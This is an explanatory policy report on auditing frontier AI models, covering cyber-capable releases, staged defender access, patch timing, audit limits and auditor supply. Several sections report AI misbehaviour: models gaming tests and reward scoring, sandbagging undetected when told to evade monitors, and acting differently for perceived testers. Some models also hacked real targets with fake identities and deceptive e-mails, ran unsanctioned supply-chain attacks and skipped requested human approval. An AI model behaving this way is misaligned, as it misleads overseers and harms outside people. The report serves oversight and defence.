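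OpenAI planned to give defenders a head start after the release by restricting the public version. A small group of "alpha testers" got the advanced cyber functions first. Wider access was to follow through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, but OpenAI gave no date. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners would have full access at first, and that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI was therefore choosing who got early access from among organisations it also hoped to sell to.

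The tiers greatly affect what a defender can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%.

Several outside firms tested Astra before its release. Irregular, a security company, gave it 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The firm concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But in OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. Since the Critical threshold depends on hardened targets, an auditor with only Irregular's results might have rated the model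 lower than OpenAI did.

Four other private firms tried to get past Astra's safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI's own automated searches found some new ways to get help with exploits, which the company then worked to block.

In November OpenAI offered selected customers GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it says outperforms Astra on most hacking tasks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that these customers belong to a separate tier for people who carry out simulated attacks.

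Both companies found the danger themselves and held back without a law requiring an audit. A compulsory audit would add most where a developer had not looked hard for such abilities, or had found them and still wanted to release the model.

### What a four-week hold would achieve

Suppose an audit shows that a new model can find 6,000 severe flaws in widely used software, and a regulator holds the model back for four weeks. Defenders receive the full list and fix 100 flaws a week. On release day they have fixed 400, or about 7%, and attackers can look for the other 5,600. At 500 a week, defenders would have fixed 2,000, or 33%.

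| Length of hold | Fixed at 100 a week | Fixed at 500 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 400 (7%) | 2,000 (33%) |
| 8 weeks | 800 (13%) | 4,000 (67%) |
| 12 weeks | 1,200 (20%) | 6,000 (100%) |
| 20 weeks | 2,000 (33%) | 6,000 (100%) |

The slower defenders would need a 20-week hold to fix as many flaws as the faster ones fix in four weeks. Doubling either the repair rate or the length of the hold doubles the number of flaws fixed by release day, but faster repair keeps helping after the release. Eight weeks after the four-week hold ends, the faster defenders have finished the list, while the slower ones still have 4,800 flaws to fix. Faster repair also avoids delaying the model for people who want it for medicine or accounting.

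The table overstates defenders' protection because it counts a flaw as fixed once a patch exists. If users take two weeks to install each patch, only patches from the first two weeks of a four-week hold will be installed by release day. Those patches would close 200 flaws at the slower rate and 1,000 at the faster one.

Patches also take time to write. In May, Anthropic reported that severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably includes only flaws that had been patched, and 455 of the 530 severe flaws the company had reported by then had no known patch.

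The order in which defenders fix flaws can matter even more than how fast they fix them. Suppose that 300 of the 6,000 flaws account for 90% of the expected damage, perhaps because they are in programs that hospitals and banks connect to the internet. Defenders who fix flaws in random order for four weeks remove about 7% of the expected damage. If they can identify the 300 and fix those first, they remove about 90% in three weeks at the same pace. Even if only half of the 300 are among the first 400 flaws they fix, they remove about 45%.

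Real defenders would do worse than this, because attackers would turn to the flaws that remained and nobody can pick out the worst flaws perfectly. Outside reviewers concluded that many flaws Mythos Preview rated as severe were less serious or not real. A working exploit is better evidence of danger than a model's rating, so defenders who aren't allowed to use a model to write exploits will find it harder to decide what to fix first.

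### When rivals catch up

Delaying a model's release for an audit gives defenders little extra time once attackers can use an equally capable model from another developer. A model with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's appeared within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. These tests measured what GPT-5.5 could do under controlled conditions, and OpenAI may have limited what the public could do with it.

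A compulsory hold has an advantage over a voluntary one because it would apply to every developer under the same law. If only Anthropic holds back, attackers can wait for a careless competitor to release a similar model. But a national law has much less power over a foreign developer, especially one that publishes its model's weights.

Open-weight models set a harder limit on how much time an audit can give defenders, because nobody can recall them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that the best of them trail the closed frontier by four to seven months. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier closed models that performed about as well.

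The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw or figuring out how a program works. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. One of these simulations would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

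AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it ran few such simulations. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could attack a well-run company. However, AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it did not try hard to get the best performance from them.

The most important caveat is that AISI measured only how long open-weight developers took to match the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. It does not claim that they will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April equally fast. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, another open-weight model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. This suggests that the newest abilities may be harder to copy, although a margin on a test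 cannot be converted directly into months of lag.

If the estimated lag of four to seven months is right, it limits how much delaying release would help defenders in the invented example. At 100 fixes a week, they would have fixed about 1,700 of the 6,000 flaws (28%) after four months and about 3,000 (50%) after seven, and holding the model back any longer would add little. At 500 a week, they would finish in 12 weeks, before even the shorter lag had passed. The true lag might be longer if withholding the model prevents rivals from training their own models on its answers.

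Attackers who wait for an open-weight model may also pay less. AISI estimates that one long run of a network attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The safeguards did little to hinder the testers, who repeated the request when DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task.

### Defenders who were not selected

Delaying a model's release also keeps it from defenders. Hyperdimensional argues that society can get the defensive benefits of frontier AI only by distributing it broadly, since nobody knows in advance who will find the best uses for it. On this view, if a developer or an official chooses who gets access, they will leave out many of the people who most need help.

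Anthropic's numbers give this argument some support. In June, when about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, the company said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

One of those left out was the maintainer of the OCaml programming language whose AI agents found an exploit from little more than a rumour. According to a reader's comment below Schneier's post in September, he had asked publicly for Glasswing access and was using his own Claude account and DeepSeek's open-weight model instead.

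Filters can also hinder defenders who do have access. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model (The Vanguard USA, relaying a TechCrunch report). Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 through ten simulated attacks, five times each. With Defense Access, the filters interrupted 46 of the 50 attempts and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, the filters interrupted none and 34 succeeded (Help Net Security).

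Supporters of staged access can reply that a defender doesn't need the model to benefit from it. If Microsoft uses it to repair Windows, a small clinic is safer as soon as it installs the update. Public agencies with access can help secure software whose makers have none. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how Poland's computer emergency team used the company's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik, a maker of network equipment. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that these stopped the attacks it had observed.

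They can also reply that fixing flaws is now the bottleneck. If a thousand more people scan the same open-source program, its two volunteer maintainers will mostly receive a thousand more reports. This is a good reason to delay access for outsiders who want to search other people's code, but not for the maintainers, who could use the model to sort those reports and write patches. Staged access would therefore help more if the people who repair widely used software got access first, however small their projects. Anthropic now lets open-source maintainers apply for Defense Access and its most capable models, six months after it admitted the first large companies.

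Defenders who are not selected also keep some useful tools. Anthropic says its public models can still review code, patch known flaws and look for vulnerabilities in the user's own source code.

### Speeding up repair

Direct support for repair would help whether or not a law requires audits, and the simplest form is money. So far AI companies have mostly given defenders access to their models. Alongside its $100 million in free use, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

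Paying maintainers could add many more fixes. Suppose, hypothetically, that an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year and fixes two flaws a week. Then $4 million would pay for 20 engineers for a year, who would add 40 fixes a week, compared with the 23 or so that maintainers have made for Anthropic's open-source reports. A new engineer may need months to learn an unfamiliar program, which is a reason to pay existing volunteers for more of their time before hiring newcomers.

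AI tools can do some of the work of fixing flaws. OpenAI's Defense Factory uses agents to trace a reported flaw through the code and propose a patch, which engineers review and test. A companion product checks whether the patch blocks the exploit (Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026)).

OpenAI has also used its models on Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The work cost $1.2 million and covered 948 possible flaws, or about $1,270 each. The Vanguard USA cites CyberScoop as reporting that the maintainers had patched all the flaws, but TechCrunch as reporting that OpenAI had prepared the patches. Patching them all would be a major success, but if OpenAI had only prepared the patches, the maintainers still had much of the work ahead.

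Governments can legally require vendors of commercial software to repair it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of software and connected devices to deal with vulnerabilities without delay and to supply free security updates for as long as they support the product, normally at least five years. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must report it to the maintainer and share any fix they have written. This moves some repair work from volunteers to companies that profit from the volunteers' code.

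As adopted, the act requires companies, from September 2026, to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours. From December 2027, companies must also repair flaws "without delay", but the act doesn't set a number of days, so a company with 10,000 open flaws could argue for a long time about what the phrase means. The act largely exempts open-source software that nobody sells, which is where Anthropic's reports are piling up. But unlike an audit of an AI model, it covers flaws no matter who finds them or with which tool.

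The Cyber Resilience Act should also speed up the installation of fixes, because it requires automatic security updates by default where suitable. Anthropic advises software makers to release fixes more often and to be more persistent with customers who run outdated versions. It advises companies to spend less time testing updates before installing them, although this makes them more likely to install a faulty one.

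Some protection doesn't depend on patches. A hospital can turn off network services it doesn't need, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep records that reveal a break-in. These steps also help with old equipment that will never get an update, and with flaws that an attacker finds before anyone else does.

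## What can an audit find, and what can it miss?

An audit can show that a model has a dangerous ability or that one of its safeguards fails. It can rarely show that a model lacks an ability or that a safeguard always works, because the testers may not have tried an approach that would have succeeded. The value of a clean result depends on what the developer claimed and how much the auditor could see.

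The table covers four claims that developers make about frontier models.

| Claim | Main test | Access the test needs | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do X | Testers try hard to make the model do X | A version without safeguards, ample computing power, full records of each attempt | These testers could not get the model to do X with this much effort |
| Safeguards stop X | Red-teamers attack the finished product | The same model and filters that customers will get | The safeguards withstood this much effort by these attackers |
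| The model behaves as intended | Many realistic runs, and a search of the model's reasoning and internal activity | Records of real use, unedited reasoning, ideally the model's internals | In conditions like those of the test, failures are probably rarer than a stated limit |
| The weights are secure | Attempted break-ins and a review of who can reach the weights | The company's computers, access records and staff | The auditor found no way in at the time |

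For high-risk uses such as lending, the claim about behaviour usually matters most.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

If a model completes a task even once during an audit, the audit has shown that the model can do it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the task may be beyond the model or the testers may have given it too little time or a poor prompt. Most tests also cap the computing power that an AI agent can use on a task. AISI has shown that raising the cap changes how difficult a task the agent can solve and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. A well-funded attacker can use more computing power than the auditor did, so a report that a model failed means little unless it states the cap.

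The test questions may be faulty too. Researchers from AISI and several universities reviewed more than 440 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, and found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Jurnalul's *Experții găsesc defecte în sute de teste*. They warned that some of the scores might be irrelevant or misleading.

Models can also cheat, and then the result depends on how the auditor scores the cheating. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "50% time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. On METR's standard set-up, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy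 that the task forbids. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest of the three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest. The lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A law that barred models with a time horizon above 50 hours would have allowed GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual rule and blocked it under either of the other two.

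None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. Counting it as success gives the model credit for a shortcut that may not exist in real work, though someone worried about hacking might want to measure the ability to find such shortcuts. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and only five of the 228 tasks in the set take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

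METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That conclusion may well be correct, but it depends partly on the developer's own numbers.

AI models often cheat on tests. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests models at its own expense, measured how often models gamed the scoring in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, citing TechCrunch. Auditors therefore have to read the records of what a model did, because they cannot detect cheating from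 the score alone.

### Claims about safeguards

A test of what a model can do provides little information about its safeguards. OpenAI later explained that AISI had disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filters in its July test to measure the model's underlying ability. The result therefore does not show how often the filters fail.

A safeguard that stops almost every attempt may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying after a refusal, so an auditor should measure how it holds up over many attempts. In one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives the attacker a fixed number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists every one, which is a much harder standard than an average. Astra resisted 99.79% of automated attempts to redirect it with malicious instructions hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%. If each attempt had the same independent 0.21% chance of working,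 an attacker would get through about 19% of the time with 100 attempts and about 88% of the time with 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some attacks never work even when repeated.

A clean result also depends on who attacked the model. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates "universal jailbreaks" even against the best-defended systems. These prompts get around a model's refusals on many subjects. A red team that finished in January could not have used the technique. An audit report should therefore state how skilled the attackers were and how long they had.

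For open-weight models, the auditor also has to consider users who retrain the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, consider it especially valuable for evaluators to be able to retrain the model too. In October 2026, AISI looked at one safeguard for open-weight protein models, removing dangerous material from their training data. It found the method effective but warned that the protection might not survive further training.

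### What 300 clean runs prove

If an auditor watches a model carry out 300 representative tasks and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be well above zero. A model that fails each task with probability p has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰ chance of completing all 300 without a failure. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. For n tasks without a failure, this limit is approximately 3/n.

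At a million uses a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. The model may be far better than that, but the auditor cannot tell from 300 runs. Lowering the upper limit to 100 failures a day would take about 30,000 clean runs, and lowering it to one a day would take about three million. Whether 100 failures a day is acceptable depends on how serious they are. A hundred break-ins a day would be a disaster, whereas a hundred badly formatted tables would be no reason to stop a release.

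The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred slight variations on ten scenarios contain much less information than 300 different tasks. Wording alone can make a large difference. When AISI tested whether 17 text models would admit to being AI, the phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. An auditor who writes every question in the same style may miss failures that ordinary users would soon find.

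Records of real use are a better source of test cases. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's work with Codex, its coding agent, and recorded about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample is large and realistic, but OpenAI's engineers probably use the agent differently from a hospital or a bank. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

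### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic sample can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. In a 2025 study, researchers from Apollo and MATS, a research training programme, showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The leading models of the time distinguished tests from real use almost as well as people did, though they overestimated how often they were being tested, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*.

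Testers can try to remove the clues, but some are hard to hide. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in a closed test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's countermeasures. Testers also sometimes write part of a conversation on the model's behalf to see how it continues. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, spotted 9–35% of the inserted passages that contradicted its preferences and raised no false alarms.

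The tester's identity can also affect the result. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab and one of the four groups that OpenAI later engaged, published a study of "user awareness" by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, who gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. They used 280 identities, with 70 each of well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet models received the user's name, e-mail address and occupation through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

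The model completed four tasks of about 100 items each. In one, it chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and rated its confidence that it would really act that way. In the others, it estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded an answer out of ten, and responded to requests that might be harmful.

With famous AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own behaviour than with ordinary users, and 1.5 points less confident about solving hard problems. It gave grades 0.11 points lower and refused about as many borderline requests. These average differences are small, but some individuals produced larger ones. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident about its own behaviour and treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. Of 24 models from six families,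 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

When Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment on the open-weight GLM-5.2, an invented person with an e-mail address at Redwood Research, the safety non-profit, produced the second-largest overall shift. This result is especially awkward for auditors, because a model might react to them in the same way. The same invented person ranked only 37th with Claude, however, so auditors cannot assume that every model will.

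Reading the model's reasoning used to help. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces, but the newest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%, even though their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, as saying, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

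The study does not show whether models hide dangerous abilities from people who look like testers, which is the most important question for auditors. It mostly used fixed prompts to measure what models said about themselves and others, and hardly measured their performance on critical work. The team also selected tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. Several others had shown none, including one in which the model judged whether transcripts contained cheating, so effects on a typical audit task may be smaller. Nobody knows why training produced the shifts, which makes it hard to predict where else they will appear. In the meantime, auditors can repeat some of their tests under ordinary names and see whether the results match.

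Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample the model when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they occur. Both have a point, but Chiodo's advice is especially hard to follow in an audit before release, when the only real use is inside the company.

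Deliberate underperformance would be worse than a small shift in confidence. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to evade its monitors, could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, though this does not show that it would do so without the instruction. METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's checks would probably have caught more serious tendencies too. If a later model misbehaves much less, METR says, it may have improved or may just have learned to avoid detection, and ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish the two.

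### Access, data and computing power

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured what an auditor gains from each of the three. Researchers had mostly argued about access alone. In 2024, some considered black-box access the necessary minimum, while others thought it insufficient for a rigorous audit. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams search for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send prompts did not.

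Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to audit models. They varied how much of the audited model's internal activity the probe could access, how many queries or example conversations it received, and how large it was, which they used to measure computing power. They tested combinations of these resources to see when more of one made up for less of another.

**Fairness.** In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into "yes" and "no", and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04–0.10 for all but the smaller probes, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02–0.10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01–0.03,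 which makes sense because the gap depends entirely on the classifier's outputs.

This is the most useful result for high-risk uses such as hiring. The tool in the earlier example selects 25% of men and 20% of women. An auditor who checked 50 of each would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, too large to distinguish the 5-point gap from no gap. With 5,000 of each, the margin would shrink to about 1.6 points. A law that gave this auditor the model's weights but only 100 applications would not provide enough data to detect the gap.

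The second task was to detect manipulation, where a developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers used another 1,500 small classifiers. They scored the probe by how often it rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Access to the classifier's internals raised the average score by about 0.19 in total. Queries beyond about 100 per classifier added little.

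The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In each conversation, the model had instructions either to tell the truth or to deceive the user about simple statements. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instructions. With 3,000 conversations and no access to the model's internal layers, the probe scored 0.90 on average. With one internal layer, it scored 0.92 using 100 conversations and 0.98 using 3,000. Further layers usually added 0.01 or less. Limited access to a model's internals could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit, at least for this task.

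The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With all the data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie some probes did no better than guessing. Training on more examples of the original kind often made the probes even worse at detecting new kinds, probably because they became too specialised. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance what form any deception might take, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how well such a probe might do.

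The results on the first two tasks are weak evidence about frontier models. Each classifier takes five numbers as input and has fewer than 900 parameters, so its inner layers may retain clear traces of the input. A frontier model produces open-ended text, and an auditor might have to search an enormous amount of internal activity without knowing what to look for. Goyal and colleagues could also train their probes on more than 1,000 classifiers for which they knew the right answer, but nobody has that many frontier models with known faults.

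The third task comes closer in scale, but the models lied because someone had told them to, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise the effects of that instruction. None of the tasks tested hacking ability, the strength of safeguards or the security of weights. Still, the study makes a good case for deciding access, data and computing power together for each purpose of an audit. The developer usually decides these now. Goyal and colleagues note that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days and could not query the main model involved.

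Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. A staff member can explain in ten minutes which of 40 test reports led the company to delay a release.

### Security of the weights

An auditor can check some security claims more conclusively than claims about behaviour. OpenAI says it encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and has tightened access to them. An auditor with access to the company's systems can confirm whether the encryption is on and who holds the keys without estimating from a sample, and testers can then try to break in.

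An auditor's failure to break in does not prove the weights are safe. There may be a vulnerability nobody has found, or an employee with legitimate access may be willing to sell a copy. A thief may have copied the weights before the audit and left no trace. Because AI finds new software flaws every week, a favourable report can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit conclusions in general can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each report to state the conditions under which it remains valid.

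The audit itself creates some security risk. White-box access gives an auditor the best evidence about a model's behaviour, but Charnock and colleagues explain that it also makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, but auditors are still one more group they have to guard against.

### What outside assessors have found

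Outsiders have found faults that developers missed, sometimes quickly. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of about three weeks. They found several new flaws in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified this. The public received a summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI.

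During AISI's tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 actions aimed at compromising real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive e-mails. AISI had given them live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. A more closed environment would have protected outsiders, but AISI might then have missed the behaviour.

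Different testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But in simulations that AISI described in September, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach their victims through software they rely on. Both findings can be accurate, because a model may improve in most situations and get worse in a few. This is a good reason to let outside testers design their own scenarios, as they may think of situations the developer did not.

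People can miss such findings even when they are published. Astra's system card described independent tests in which the model attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and sometimes went ahead without the human approval it had requested. The launch announcement omitted these findings, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security vendor Socket. Customers who read only the announcement would have read that the model was safer than its predecessor but nothing about the simulated attacks.

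## Are there enough auditors?

There are not enough auditors to examine every frontier model before release, but only tens or hundreds more are needed. Auditing every high-risk use, such as hiring or lending software, could take more than a thousand people, but that work is easier to teach. For frontier models, donors have recently supplied money faster than the best-known evaluator can find people to hire.

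### Who could do the work

That evaluator is METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is nearly twice the roughly $38 million that The Audacious Project, a group of donors, promised in 2024 for a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND (RAND, 2024).

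In April 2026, the Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person non-profit. In November, METR's website named 25 technical and seven operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy team. Many of them do research as well as assessments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), one report on models that were already public, lists 11 contributors.

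METR's list of its publications shows how much work a staff of this size does. Between January and early November 2026, it includes two pre-release model evaluations, four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and two attempts to defeat a company's system for monitoring its agents. All eight concerned Anthropic or OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes one broader study, which also covered the most capable internal models at Google and Meta.

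The other specialists have narrower subjects. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers, and Transluce studies how models behave and how well developers test them. Goodfire examines models' inner workings, Irregular tests hacking skill, and SecureBio covers biological risks. Vals AI measures how well models do professional work such as law and finance. It and Faculty, a British AI company, could supply tests or testers. None of these groups covers everything a full audit would include.

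Government institutes have an advantage in national security subjects. Britain's AISI has run many of the most informative hacking tests, and it partly funds METR. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has a $15 million budget and has been less stable. Hyperdimensional wrote in June that the administration had hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI and fired him within days. The remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. If a law relied on CAISI to examine every model, those examinations could therefore stall if the White House changed its mind.

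Accounting and product-testing firms have far more people than current AI auditors. Brundage told Fortune that such firms could move into AI auditing, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has a co-author who works at the testing company UL Solutions. An accountant who has never trained a model can check who approved a release and whether the safety team had time to object, but finding a way around the model's safeguards requires a technical specialist.

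### How long assessments have taken

Evaluations before release have been short and narrow. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it in 2025. METR did not assess the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intended) or the risk that people would misuse it, for instance to make biological weapons. In September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It considered only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and did not try to verify that the company had complied with its safety policy.

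Assessors who work inside a company have usually had more time. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks on one question, which was again how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay from early December, with a more complete assessment planned for early 2027.

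The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had the least time relative to the size of their task. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave the three researchers two days on site and later invited them back twice.

| Assessment | People | Time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 before release (METR) | Unknown | Up to 4 weeks | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5.5 before release (METR) | Unknown | 2 weeks of access | Unknown |
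| Anthropic's monitoring of its agents (METR) | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents (METR and Redwood) | 2 | About 3 weeks | 6 |
| Hugging Face attack (METR and Redwood) | 3 | 6 days on site | About 4 on site |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic (METR) | Unknown | 11 weeks | Unknown |
| Subversion by OpenAI's models (Apollo, planned) | 6 | 4 months | About 104 |
| OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce, planned) | Unknown | 6 weeks | Unknown |

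The last column assumes that everyone works full time. Even the largest of these projects covers one subject at one company.

In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools, similar to what its own risk assessors have (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. "Employee-level access means employee-level volume," he told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, and he expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice. His objection is fair if the six are supposed to cover everything, but it is weaker if they can pick a few important questions and say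 openly what they left out.

### An estimate of demand

The number of full-time auditors needed depends on three quantities:

auditors = audits per year × person-weeks per audit ÷ working weeks per year

Suppose eight developers each release six models a year, every audit takes ten people four weeks, and an auditor works 46 weeks a year. The 48 audits then require 1,920 person-weeks, or about 42 full-time auditors.

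Eight developers is a reasonable estimate. In February 2025, METR listed Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as having published frontier safety policies. It listed no Chinese developers. Six releases a year is a guess, and would be too low for the busiest companies if every small update counted.

The result depends most on how much work each audit is assumed to take. An audit of 40 person-weeks is much bigger than METR's three-week projects but less than half the size of Apollo's. The table shows the results if each audit uses one team like Apollo's, or four such teams to cover the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues name.

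| What auditors examine | Person-weeks per audit | Full-time auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 48 frontier releases | 40 | 42 |
| 48 frontier releases, one Apollo-sized team | 104 | 109 |
| 48 frontier releases, four Apollo-sized teams | 416 | 434 |
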